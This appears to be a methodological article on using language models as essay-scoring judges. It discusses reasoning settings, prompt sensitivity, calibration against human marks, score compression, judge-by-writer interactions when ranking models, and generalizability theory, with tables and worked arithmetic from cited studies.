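Older comparisons between models do not favour reasoning. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (Frohn, 2026) cites an experiment by Yoshida in which two small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, did worse on TOEFL11 than GPT-4o mini, partly because they scored essays too high. On Hua and colleagues' Chinese emails, by contrast, o1 gave lower scores than the examiner on average. In *Can AI grade your essays?*, o1's ratings differed significantly from teachers' on all but two criteria. But these models differ from the others in far more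 than their reasoning, so the comparisons are weak evidence of how reasoning affects scores.

Frohn varied the setting within each model, using conversations in which high-school students explained their answers to mathematics questions. The students' side of each conversation averaged about 15 to 22 words. The table shows how closely the models agreed with human raters on whether a student met each criterion, measured by Cohen's kappa.

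| Reasoning setting | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 Mini | GPT-5.4 Nano | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None or minimal | 0.701 | 0.756 | 0.750 | not available | 0.713 |
| Low | 0.760 | 0.705 | 0.700 | 0.794 | 0.710 |
| Medium | 0.759 | 0.752 | 0.743 | 0.788 | 0.782 |
| High | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.742 | 0.793 | 0.771 |

Accuracy rose with reasoning overall, but the effect varied by model. GPT-5.4 improved with any amount of reasoning, while its two smaller versions got worse at the low reasoning setting and recovered at higher ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed.

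The names of the reasoning settings don't reliably indicate how much a model reasons. In a sample of 20 conversations, Gemini 3 Flash generated no reasoning tokens at "low" and averages of 716 at "medium" and 417 at "high". Its scores at "minimal" and "low" are therefore better read as two runs without reasoning.

Results for mathematical proofs are also mixed. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement with the reference grades stayed at 84% when it did about four times as much reasoning, although ten of its 200 pass-or-fail decisions changed. GPT-OSS-120B's agreement rose from 72% at its lowest reasoning setting to 84% at its highest. Neither result transfers directly to essays, because a judge can check the steps of a proof, whereas the difference between a 3 and a 4 for organization is partly a matter of taste.

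Reasoning can also affect how a model reads the rubric. *One Scale, Four Texts* tested models on grading schemes with gaps or overlaps. For example, a scheme with a gap might award a pass for 50 to 59 marks and a merit for 61 to 70, leaving out 60. Without reasoning, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next often repaired such gaps without saying so. With reasoning and an instruction to read the scheme literally, it made fewer silent repairs in 23 of 40 comparisons and more in only one. Claude Haiku 4.5 still repaired most gaps with reasoning on. If an essay rubric has a gap between two score levels, changing the reasoning setting may therefore change which essays fall into it.

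## Which choices matter most, and testing a prompt against human marks

Experiments that change only the rubric, the examples or the reasoning in a scoring prompt do not show which of these choices matters most. Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026) varied three choices together in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 153 psychology essays by undergraduates at three UK universities. Examiners had already marked the essays on the UK percentage scale, where 70 or more earns a First, the top degree class. In the full collection of 764 essays, the marks averaged 63.5, with a standard deviation of 10.1.

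### Three choices and 27 prompts

Each choice had three versions.

| Choice | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric detail | No rubric | A short description of each grade band | The full rubric for the assignment |
| Mark distribution | No information | For example, that about 25% of the cohort receive a First | The same, with a warning that language models compress scores |
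| Scoring strategy | One overall mark straight away | Substance, evidence and clarity assessed separately, then one mark | A grade band first, with evidence for and against it, then a mark within the band |

Combining the versions in every possible way gives 27 prompts. Each judge scored all 153 essays with each prompt, which gave 27 values of the root mean squared error (RMSE) per judge. Corsi and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation among these 27 values each choice explained:

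share explained = 9 × Σ (average RMSE of a version − overall average)² / Σ (RMSE of a prompt − overall average)²

The numerator sums over the three versions of one choice, each used in nine prompts, and the denominator sums over all 27 prompts. The table gives the shares with their 95% intervals.

| Choice | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric detail | not significant | not significant | 57% (29 to 78) |
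| Mark distribution | 24% (3 to 48) | not significant | not significant |
| Scoring strategy | 32% (6 to 56) | 35% (8 to 60) | not significant |

The intervals are very wide. A choice with no effect would still explain about 8% of the variation on average, because three averages, each of nine noisy values, never match exactly. Only Gemini's interval lies well above that level.

Corsi and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to the prompt differs from model to model. Gemini's response to rubric detail is good evidence for this, but Claude and GPT-5.4 look much alike on scoring strategy. Proving that two judges differ takes a direct comparison, not just a significant result for one and a non-significant result for the other, and the paper does not give the non-significant shares.

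The shares also do not show how much a choice changes the error in marks. If all of Gemini's RMSE values lay between 7.0 and 7.4, rubric detail could explain 57% of the variation and still be unimportant. Corsi and colleagues do not report which version of each choice gave the lowest average error, so someone using Gemini would know to test several levels of rubric detail, but not which level to expect to work.

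### Small effects on scores, larger effects on error

A second analysis used the scores of individual essays instead of each prompt's RMSE. The three choices together explained only 2.0% of the variance in scores for Gemini, 1.2% for Claude and 0.4% for GPT-5.4. These figures are consistent with the much larger shares above, because individual scores vary mainly with essay quality, which doesn't add to the differences in RMSE between prompts when they are all tested on the same essays.

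A prompt can explain little of the variance in scores and still add substantially to the error against human marks. In an invented example, a judge's scores have a standard deviation of 10 marks across essays, and a new prompt lowers every score by 3. When the scores from both prompts are pooled, the essays contribute a variance of 100 and the prompts a variance of 1.5² = 2.25, so the prompt explains about 2% of the total. Suppose the judge was already 5 marks too harsh on average under the old prompt, and its differences from the human marks had a standard deviation of 6. The new prompt then raises the RMSE from √(5² + 6²) = 7.8 to √(8² + 6²) = 10.0.

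A shift shared by every essay stays the same size when errors are averaged across a cohort, whereas random errors in opposite directions cancel out. This is more exact than Corsi and colleagues' description of small biases as adding up. Lowering every score by 3 marks, for example, can change the RMSE by at most 3 marks.

This explanation is somewhat uncertain because Corsi and colleagues say they used partial η², which normally excludes stable differences between essays when the same essays are scored repeatedly. If their calculation excluded those differences, the small percentages would mean that the prompts mostly moved different essays by different amounts. That would be closer to re-ranking the essays than to shifting all their scores together, and it would be harder to correct.

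### The gap between the best and worst prompts

The RMSE gap between the best and worst conditions was 3.8 to 5.1 points, depending on the university. The last column shows the error from giving every essay the average human mark.

| University | Best condition | RMSE | Worst condition | RMSE | Average mark for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gemini: full rubric, distribution and warning, immediate mark | 5.84 | Claude: no rubric, no distribution, immediate mark | 10.94 | 6.95 |
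| B | GPT-5.4: full rubric, no distribution, grade band first | 9.74 | Gemini: full rubric, distribution, immediate mark | 13.89 | 11.44 |
| C | Gemini: no rubric, distribution and warning, immediate mark | 6.40 | Claude: no rubric, no distribution, separate qualities first | 10.19 | 7.02 |

At every university, the best and worst conditions come from different judges. The gap at university A therefore reflects differences both between Gemini and Claude and between their prompts. The gap for any single judge cannot be larger than the one in the table and may be much smaller. A teacher who has already chosen a judge needs the results for the best and worst of that judge's 27 prompts, which the paper does not list.

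Corsi and colleagues also picked the best and worst combinations of judge and prompt using the same essays they used to measure the error, and they warn that this exaggerates the gap. With 50 essays, an RMSE is uncertain by roughly 10%. If all 81 combinations had a true RMSE of 7 and their measured values varied independently, the lowest measured value would be about 5.3 and the highest about 8.7. The actual measurements are correlated because every prompt scores the same essays, so chance would produce a smaller gap, but still some gap.

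The samples at universities A and C may also have been smaller than the stated average of about 50 essays per university. At university C, the best and worst conditions put 50.0% and 32.4% of essays in the right grade band, which fits 17 and 11 essays out of 34. At university A, 74.1% and 48.1% fit 20 and 13 out of 27. OpRaise's full report on the project, *AI in University Assessment*, gives totals of 133, 172 and 456 essays for the three universities, and a fifth of each would be about 27, 34 and 91. In a sample of 27, one essay changes the percentage by almost four points.

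Even after selection from 81 conditions, the best ones improved on the average-mark baseline by only 1.1, 1.7 and 0.6 points. They probably captured some real differences in quality, but left much of the variation in human marks unexplained.

The worst conditions did 2.5 to 4.0 points worse than the average mark, and Corsi and colleagues say that a poor prompt "actively destroys signal". RMSE alone cannot show this, because a large offset raises it even when the judge ranks the essays perfectly. The comparison is also uneven, because the average is calculated from the human marks, while the worst prompts at universities A and C included neither a rubric nor any information about the marks.

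### Telling the judge how marks are distributed

Including the mark distribution in the prompt may help for the same reason. If a quarter of essays receive a First, that gives some indication of how generously the university marks. But the judge usually scores one essay at a time, and the distribution doesn't show which essays belong in the top quarter. It can therefore correct the level of the scores, and perhaps their spread, but does little to improve their ranking.

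The choice had a significant effect only for Claude. The best conditions at universities A and C included both the distribution and the warning about compression. At university B, the best condition included neither, and the worst included only the distribution. These are only the best and worst of many conditions, so they don't show whether the warning worked.

The judges' marks were still compressed under the prompts the project eventually selected. OpRaise divided the spread of each judge's marks by the spread of the human marks, so 1 means no compression. This ratio ranged from 0.47 for Gemini at Cambridge to 0.82 for Claude at Nottingham.

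A stated distribution can also be wrong for the essays being marked. If this year's students write better than last year's, a prompt with last year's percentages may pull their marks down. The percentages may also not fit if a teacher copies a prompt from another university or uses one distribution for every assignment.

### Calibration step by step

Testing a prompt against human marks means using some marked essays to make decisions and others to check them. The procedure has five steps:

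1. Set aside a random group of marked essays for the final test.
2. Score the remaining essays with each candidate prompt and choose one.
3. Calculate the chosen prompt's mean signed error, which is its offset.
4. Subtract the offset from every new score. If the offset is −4, this adds 4 marks.
5. Score the test essays, apply the same correction and compare the results with the human marks.

The choice of prompt in step 2 should account for the later correction. Suppose prompt P has an offset of −4 and its differences from the human marks have a standard deviation of 5, while prompt Q has no offset and a standard deviation of 6. Q looks better before correction, with an RMSE of 6.0 against P's 6.4, but removing the offset lowers P's RMSE to 5.0. Corsi and colleagues selected prompts by uncorrected RMSE, which can reject a prompt like P.

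The test in step 5 needs a comparison with the average mark from the earlier essays, because a small average error after correction is no evidence that the judge can tell good work from bad. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), a study of occupational tasks rather than essays, reports that calibration against workers' ratings almost eliminated the judges' average bias, but that a constant fitted without any judge did nearly as well. Correcting the average still left the share of items above the acceptance threshold wrong by a median of 10.7 percentage points. An essay judge with a correct average could likewise pass too many or too few students.

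If the prompt is adjusted after someone looks at the test results, the test essays become selection essays, and testing then requires a new group. The OpRaise project reserved 611 essays when it chose its prompts, but its report gives results for all 761, including those used to choose the prompts. These results are therefore not a clean test, though most of the essays were new.

The report combined the three judges in a weighted average, with more weight for judges that had made smaller errors on the selection essays.

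| University | Essays in the right grade band | Average absolute difference | QWK | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

The highest share of essays in the right band fell from 74% on the selection essays to 63% here, and the lowest fell from 42% to 35%. Selection bias would produce such a drop, but the change from single judges to a combined mark may have contributed.

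The judge, prompt, essay task and criterion can each change the offset, so the correction needs a new estimate when any of them changes. With Kucia and colleagues' short prompt, Llama 3.1 70B scored essays 0.66 points too low on average across the six ELLIPSE criteria. Adding 0.66 to every score would leave grammar 0.38 points too low and make cohesion 0.54 points too high.

### How many marked essays an offset needs

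Kucia and colleagues calculated the smallest sample needed to detect an offset. They started with five essays and drew 10,000 bootstrap samples from them, meaning random samples in which the same essay can appear more than once. They calculated the mean signed error of each sample and took the range containing the middle 95% of those means. They repeated the process, adding five essays each time, until the range excluded zero.

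The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 70B. Each cell has two numbers because the researchers analysed two parts of each collection separately.

| Essays | Criterion | Short prompt | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE | Grammar | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| ELLIPSE | Conventions | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| ELLIPSE | Vocabulary | 5 and 10 | 5 and 5 |
| ELLIPSE | Cohesion | 70 and 85 | 10 and 5 |
| DREsS | Language | 20 and 10 | 10 and 5 |
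| DREsS | Organization | 525 and 25 | 155 and 15 |
| DREsS | Content | 95 and 100 | 340 and not reached |
| ASAP 2.0 | Overall score | 20 and 20 | 515 and 1,460 |

"Not reached" means that even all 6,508 essays in the part did not reveal an offset. Kucia and colleagues conclude that criteria such as grammar need very few marked essays, while criteria such as content and organization typically need many more.

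The size of the offset explains most of this contrast. A standard approximation for the required number of essays is

n ≈ (1.96 × standard deviation of the differences / offset)²

For content with the short prompt, the offset was 0.18 and the standard deviation of the differences works out at roughly 0.94, so the formula gives about 105 essays, close to the 95 and 100 in the table. With the full rubric, the offset was 0.02, and the formula gives more than 8,000. Cohesion needed 70 to 85 essays when its offset was −0.12, but 10 or fewer when it was −0.55. A large number in the table therefore often means that there is little offset to correct.

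Detecting an offset also takes far fewer essays than measuring it. Grammar's offset with the short prompt was −1.04, and the differences had a standard deviation of about 0.63. Five essays would put the offset between roughly −1.6 and −0.5, which is enough to show that the judge is harsh but not enough to choose a correction. Narrowing that range to 0.1 points either side would take about 150. A sample of the size the formula gives will detect the offset only about half the time, because half of such samples show an offset smaller than the true one. Raising the chance of detection to 80% takes about twice as many essays.

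A correction that also stretches the scores requires estimating two numbers instead of one. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports that with fewer than about 40 human-rated items, the benefit of such a correction was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. More flexible corrections need even more rated items. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that, on chatbot replies, a straight-line correction reproduced the distribution of human scores better than a neural network that could fit curves when there were 100 rated items, but the neural network did better with 1,500.

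For grammar, a rough calculation from the estimated correlation and the spread of the scores suggests that just removing the offset would raise QWK from 0.20 to about 0.49 with the short prompt. With the full rubric, QWK would rise from 0.16 to only about 0.40, mainly because the scores are more compressed.

### Errors that remain after the correction

The table below uses invented marks to show which scoring errors adding a constant can and cannot correct. Three judges each score five essays, on average 5 marks too low, and the table gives each judge's scores before and after adding 5.

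| | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 | Essay 4 | Essay 5 | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human marks | 50 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 70 | |
| Offset only | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 5.0 |
| After correction | 50 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 70 | 0.0 |
| Offset and compression | 53 | 54 | 55 | 56 | 57 | 7.5 |
| After correction | 58 | 59 | 60 | 61 | 62 | 5.7 |
| Offset and re-ranking | 55 | 45 | 60 | 50 | 65 | 8.7 |
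| After correction | 60 | 50 | 65 | 55 | 70 | 7.1 |

After the correction, the first judge's marks match the human marks. The compressed judge now has the right average but gives no essay a First, although the fifth essay earned one. The third judge still ranks the first essay above the second and fourth, and its RMSE of 7.1 is the same as a teacher would get by giving every essay a 60.

Stretching the compressed scores around their average by a factor of five would restore the human marks, but only because the scores are already in the right order. Real scores contain errors in order, and stretching magnifies them. The third judge's scores correlate with the human marks at 0.5, and the straight-line correction that minimizes their RMSE halves their spread. This lowers the RMSE to 6.1 but does not fix the order.

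This explains why compression is hard to remove from real marks. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* used the same three judges as Corsi and colleagues and found the offset substantially easier to correct than the compression. For essays that human markers had given 60 to 64, the judges' marks averaged only 1.7 points too low. Across all essays, the judges marked weak essays too high and strong ones too low, and their signed errors correlated with the human marks at −0.79 to −0.83.

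Part of that correlation would arise even without compression. If a judge's scores had the same spread as the human marks and correlated with them at 0.5, its errors would still correlate with the human marks at −0.5. Reducing the spread of its scores to 60% of the human spread would make that correlation −0.80. The pattern therefore reflects both weak agreement on ranking and a narrow range of scores, so a prompt that only gets the judge to use more extreme marks could increase the error.

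Combining judges does not solve the problem when they make the same mistakes. In the same study, all three judges erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments. They also agreed with one another most closely at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the human markers.

Compression occurs with other essays too, but the direction of the offset varies. Smith, Shore and Francis had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 undergraduate bioscience essays under four prompting conditions. According to Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans*, ChatGPT's average marks were higher than the human ones in all but one case, but it gave the strongest essays lower marks than humans did. Subtracting an offset from ChatGPT's marks would have moved the marks for strong essays further from the human marks.

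### A different winner for each criterion

*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) tested many more combinations, on shorter texts. Fifteen open-weight models scored 631 answers written in German by university students. The answers responded to eight tasks in economics and medicine, with length limits of 250 to 300 words. The models were evaluated on 103 criteria, most of them yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer reaches a clear conclusion. The study had 523 configurations of model and prompt, counted separately for each task. Some prompts asked for all criteria at once, and others asked for one at a time. Some added statistics about the text or a transcript of the human raters' training session.

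The answers had no agreed marks, only separate ratings by two to five people. Baumartz and colleagues therefore replaced one person's ratings with a model's and recalculated the group's agreement, using Krippendorff's alpha. For 91 of the 103 criteria, at least one replacement maintained or raised agreement, but only 14.6% of all the replacements they tried did.

The best configuration varied by task and by criterion. In the main experiment, Nemotron 70B with the simplest prompt came first for coherence on three of the four economics tasks. Llama 3.3 70B, asked about one criterion at a time, came first for coherence on the fourth and on three of the four medical tasks. On the task about choosing a startup's location, the same Llama configuration was best for coherence, but Qwen 2.5 32B with the simplest prompt was best for the quality of the economic argument.

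Some of these winners probably came first by luck, because Baumartz and colleagues tried about 200 replacements for each criterion and chose the best one on the same answers they used to measure it. A high result can also come from replacing an unusual rater. For one economics task, the human raters' agreement on whether an answer reached a conclusion was only 0.04, apparently because one of them applied the criterion differently. Replacing a rater with GPT-OSS 120B raised agreement to 0.47.

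The study's case for using several models is that different ones did best on different criteria. It did not average their scores, despite the word "ensembles" in its title. Building a system on this basis would mean choosing a model and a prompt for each criterion and testing each choice separately on unused answers. Each task had only 48 to 122 answers, which left few for those tests.

Baumartz and colleagues also found that model size predicted agreement better than prompt design did. The relationship was weak, with a correlation of 0.23, and some small models did well. Still, it is a reason to compare a few models on marked essays before testing dozens of prompts with one of them.

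## Comparing models by their essay scores

When one judge scores two writer models to find out which writes better, a scoring error matters only if it shifts one model's scores more than the other's.

### What cancels in a comparison

Suppose several writer models answer the same essay tasks, and one judge scores every essay with every scoring prompt. Statisticians call this a fully crossed design. Each score is then a sum of effects:

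score = average + model + task + prompt + model×task + model×prompt + task×prompt + residual

The model effect is how far a writer model's essays score above or below average, and the task and prompt effects are defined the same way. The terms with a × are interactions. A model that writes unusually well about phones in schools has a positive model-by-task effect on that task. If a rubric's wording suits one model's style, that model has a positive model-by-prompt effect with that rubric. The residual covers everything else, including random variation between runs.

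Now subtract model B's average score from model A's. The overall average, the task effects, the prompt effects and the task-by-prompt effects are the same for both models, so they vanish. The difference in writing ability remains, together with the two interactions that involve the model and the residual. If those errors are independent and equally large for both models, the variance of the measured difference is

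variance = 2 × [model×task/E + model×prompt/P + residual/(E × P)]

Here E is the number of essay tasks, P is the number of scoring prompts, and each term in the brackets is the variance of that effect. The factor of 2 appears because both models contribute errors. Adding essay tasks shrinks the first and last terms, but only adding prompts shrinks the middle one.

The table shows standard errors (the square root of this variance) for invented variances of 0.20 for model-by-task, 0.02 for model-by-prompt and 0.30 for the residual.

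| Essay tasks | Scoring prompts | Scores per model | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.24 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 5 | 250 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 0.11 |

With one prompt, scoring ten times as many essays barely reduces the standard error, which would still be 0.20 with an unlimited number. Using the same 500 scores for 100 tasks and five prompts nearly halves the error, even though the model-by-prompt variance is by far the smallest of the three variances.

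### Two models under three prompts

In this invented example, two models write essays on the same tasks, and one judge scores them with three wordings of a rubric.

| Scoring prompt | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 3.7 | −0.2 |
| Average | 3.77 | 3.70 | 0.07 |

Both models score 0.6 points higher under prompt 1 than under prompt 2, so A leads by 0.2 under either prompt. Under prompt 3, B leads, so part of that prompt's effect is an interaction, meaning that it differs between the models.

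The three differences have a standard deviation of 0.23. Dividing by √3 gives a standard error of 0.13, twice the average lead of 0.07. With only three prompts, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors on either side of the average, from about −0.51 to 0.64, so the data do not show which model writes better.

A researcher who used only prompt 1 would have reported a lead of 0.2 for A. With thousands of essays, the interval around that lead could have been very narrow. It would have been correct for prompt 1, but it would not have shown whether A writes better under any reasonable wording.

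The standard error of 0.13 doesn't include how much A's lead varies from task to task. All three rows use the same essays, so the model-by-task effects are the same in each row and don't add to the spread of the differences. A claim about new essay tasks needs a wider interval that includes this variation.

### Scores from different prompts

The prompt effect cancels only if both models' scores come from the same prompts. If A's score came from prompt 1 and B's from prompt 3, A would seem to lead by 0.5. If A's score came from prompt 2 and B's from prompt 1, A would seem to trail by 0.4. This kind of mismatch can easily happen when someone copies one model's score from a published table and measures the other model themselves.

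The choice of scale can still affect scores after they are converted to a common range. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences (not essays) on four scales, with three levels of prompt detail. After conversion to a range from 1 to 7, most average errors were small, at 0.11 points overall. But changing only the scale could shift a model's average error by as much as 0.93 points. On the scale from −3 to 3, the models rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, probably because zero on that scale means "neutral" rather than the middle of the range.

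To compare scores from two prompts, the judge can rescore a shared set of essays with both and estimate the average difference between them. Another option is to correct each prompt's average error using human marks. Neither method corrects for differences between the prompts that vary from essay to essay, and rescoring all the essays with one set of prompts is usually simpler.

### Rankings under reworded prompts

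The size of the model-by-prompt interaction for essays is unknown. No study appears to have ranked writer models by scoring the same essays with several wordings of a prompt, so the evidence comes from other kinds of text.

Subasic and colleagues used their five wordings to rank four writer models: GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3.6-Plus. Each ranking used 100 texts, and they averaged the results over three separate samples. The table gives the rank correlation between wordings (Kendall's tau), how often the top model changed, and how often a model's place changed.

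| Texts | Rank correlation | Top model changed | Places changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday dialogue (DailyDialog) | 1.00 | 0 of 4 | 0% |
| Dialogue about topics (Topical-Chat) | 0.83 | 1 of 4 | 10% |
| Dialogue with personas | 0.80 | 2 of 4 | 10% |
| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.64 | 2 of 4 | 40% |
| Factual answers (SQuAD v2) | 0.18 | 3 of 4 | 43% |

The ranking was least stable for factual answers, where Qwen3.6-Plus placed anywhere from first to last. Yet individual scores for factual correctness agreed better across wordings than scores for open-ended replies did. A ranking can therefore be unstable even when the scores are stable, and vice versa.

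One possible explanation is that capable models answer factual questions about equally well, so a small interaction can reorder them. If so, close competitors in essay writing would also change rank easily. These figures cover only four models, which makes them too coarse to predict how often that would happen.

*Behind Aggregate Scores* had GPT-4.1 compare answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 requests under eight sets of instructions. The instructions used one of two sets of criteria, asked for reasoning before the verdict or a verdict alone, and either included a task description or left it out. A total score above 50 means that GPT-4.1 mini did better. It scored 53.0 to 53.9 in the four setups with reasoning and 49.4 to 49.9 in the four without, so asking for reasoning changed the nominal winner.

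The reversal is slight, since a total of 49.4 is close to a draw. Compared with the default, the simplest verdict-only setup turned 31.4% of the outcomes into ties and reversed only 4.0%. More ties pull any lead towards 50, much as compression pulls essay scores together. The verdict-only instructions also left out more than the reasoning, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

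Changing the criteria produced the opposite pattern. Putting accuracy first changed 26.9% of the individual outcomes, somewhat more than the 21.2% that changed when the default setup ran again, but most of these changes cancelled out, so the total moved by only half a point. The changes matter to someone who uses each verdict to decide which of two essays is better, but not to someone who only wants to rank the two models.

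Random variation can also change models' ranks when their scores are close. In three identical runs, GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models, because several others scored within about two points of it. A researcher who had changed the prompt before the second run might have credited the new prompt with a gain of four places.

Other results suggest that prompts often matter little. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the rankings of writer models stayed mostly the same when the scales were reversed. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compared a basic prompt, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and one that imitates looking up reference material. It concludes that the choice of prompt, including its interaction with the language model, explained little of the variance compared with other sources. The study measured individual items and observations, not writer models, so it supports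 the general point but doesn't give a figure for rankings.

### Rankings under different judges

Changing the judge usually has a larger effect than changing the prompt. The judge was the main source of variation in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment, and changing it provides better data on how an interaction changes a ranking.

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five models answer the 80 two-part questions in MT-Bench and score one another's answers from 1 to 10. The table shows the average scores that three of the models received for their answers.

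| Judge | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemini minus GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 7.91 | 8.02 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.98 | 8.81 | 8.39 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.20 | 8.67 | 6.09 | −0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.88 | 9.71 | 7.16 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.68 | 8.49 | 5.99 | 0.19 |

Gemini scores higher than GPT-5.2 with every judge except GPT-5.2 itself. Its average lead is 0.03 with a standard error of 0.13, almost the same as in the invented example. Qwen comes last with four of the judges but ties for first when it judges its own answers.

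Some judges score every writer model higher or lower than other judges do, and some favor particular writers. A rough calculation from the averages of all five writer models gives a variance of about 0.34 for the shared offsets and about 0.33 for the interactions between judge and writer. Comparing writers scored by the same judge cancels only the shared offsets, so about half of the variance due to the judge would remain.

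An interaction does not always change the models' ranking. On MindEval, a benchmark of mental-health conversations scored from 1 to 5, four of the five judges ranked the models identically, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6's lead over Qwen was 1.3 points with one of those four judges and 3.1 with another. Similarly, a scoring prompt that compresses the scores shrinks a strong model's lead over a weak one. This counts as an interaction in the formula, but it does not necessarily put the weak model ahead.

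Zhu and colleagues recommend rotating the judges so that each scores an equal share of the material. In simulated evaluations on MT-Bench with five judge scores per question, the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's top model 20% of the time with rotation, compared with 51% when a single judge gave all five scores.

Scoring prompts could rotate in the same way, provided that both models' essays on a given task get the same prompt. Each essay then needs only one score, and the variance of the difference becomes

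variance = 2 × [model×task/E + model×prompt/P + residual/E]

With the invented variances above, rotating five prompts across 500 tasks gives a standard error of 0.10, half the 0.20 from a single prompt, without more requests to the judge. The method appears to be untested for prompts, but it follows from the same arithmetic.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) shows how far chatbot leaderboards can differ between judges. Five judges compared nine systems in 4,000 contests. Two judges each ordered two of the 36 pairs of systems differently from human voters, two others each differed on six pairs, and one differed on 15. But each judge's result was within the range expected from randomly placed errors, so nine systems are too few to show whether a judge favours particular ones.

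In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini and Claude Sonnet as judges ordered 18% to 29% of model pairs differently on Arena-Hard. The researchers also tested 15 model comparisons with an expected winner. The main judge confirmed 12, and only eight held with every judge that evaluated them. Two to seven of the nine gaps between neighbours on the leaderboards were too small to distinguish from chance, because the benchmark has a limited number of questions. More questions would reduce this part of the uncertainty, which is the model-by-task term.

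### When the ranking should change

For marketing ideas, *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) also found that changing the judge often changes how the models rank. It adds that prompts rewarding clarity, brevity and structure will favour models like OpenAI's o3. This may be what whoever wrote the prompt wants, for example when a company needs short, clear copy.

*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, a Korean study, shows how much a rubric's priorities can contribute to a result. Three people marked the 24 model essays and six student essays, so the results don't depend on a language model's reading of the rubric. The models' essays averaged 71.8 out of 100 and the students' 53.4, a gap of 18.35 points. The table shows some of the 16 criteria that make up this gap.

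| Criterion | Models' average minus students' average |
|---|---|
| Spelling and other writing conventions | 4.72 |
| Suitable register for the genre | 3.47 |
| Complete paragraphs | 2.47 |
| Sentence construction | 2.15 |
| Sufficient evidence | 2.06 |
| Creative expression | −0.75 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | −1.18 |
| Creative content | −3.06 |

Conventions and register account for 8.19 points, or 44.7% of the gap. The models' essays received the maximum score for conventions in all 72 ratings and for register in 70. The models also scored much higher than the students on organization. The students had the highest average for creative content and natural phrasing, and tied with Qwen2 for creative expression.

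The rubric gives half of its points to expression. The readers based it partly on the official Korean framework, which gives expression only 10 of 45 points. Different weights would change the size of the gap, and a rubric that scored only creativity and natural phrasing would rank the students first.

The students' lead in creativity is less certain than the models' lead in conventions. The readers agreed poorly on the three criteria where students led or tied (the ICC for a single reader was at most 0.19), and they ranked the sources differently. They had helped write the rubric after learning which earlier essays came from models, and they recorded a guess about each essay's source while marking it, so their expectations about how models write may have influenced the scores. The sample included only six student essays, so the figures don't describe students in general.

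In a comparison of writer models, the prompts in the variance formula should all measure the same quality. Averaging over five paraphrases of one rubric reduces an unwanted interaction. Results from a rubric for conventions and a rubric for creativity should be reported in separate columns, because averaging them hides a real difference.

### Generalizability theory

The variance formula comes from generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement that divides the variation in test scores among its sources. A generalizability study (G study) estimates the variance from each source, such as tasks and raters. A decision study (D study) then uses those estimates to predict how reliable the scores would be with different numbers of tasks and raters.

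Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, applied it to 120 texts by 30 US college students of Chinese. Each student wrote two stories and two emails. Two trained people and seven language models, all now old, scored every text from 0 to 6. For one kind of text, the reliability of a student's average score is

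reliability = student / [student + student×task/T + student×rater/R + residual/(T × R)]

T is the number of tasks and R is the number of raters. If writer models replace students and scoring prompts replace raters, the error terms are those in brackets in the earlier formula.

When the language models were the raters, the estimated variances for stories were 0.345 for students, 0.130 for student-by-task, 0.094 for student-by-rater and 0.311 for the residual. For emails, they were 0.345, 0.433, 0.021 and 0.396, in the same order. The table shows the reliability calculated from these variances. The first row matches the published results, and the other rows follow from the formula.

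| Design | Stories | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tasks, 2 raters | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| 2 tasks, 1 rater | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Unlimited tasks, 1 rater | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| 2 tasks, unlimited raters | 0.84 | 0.61 |

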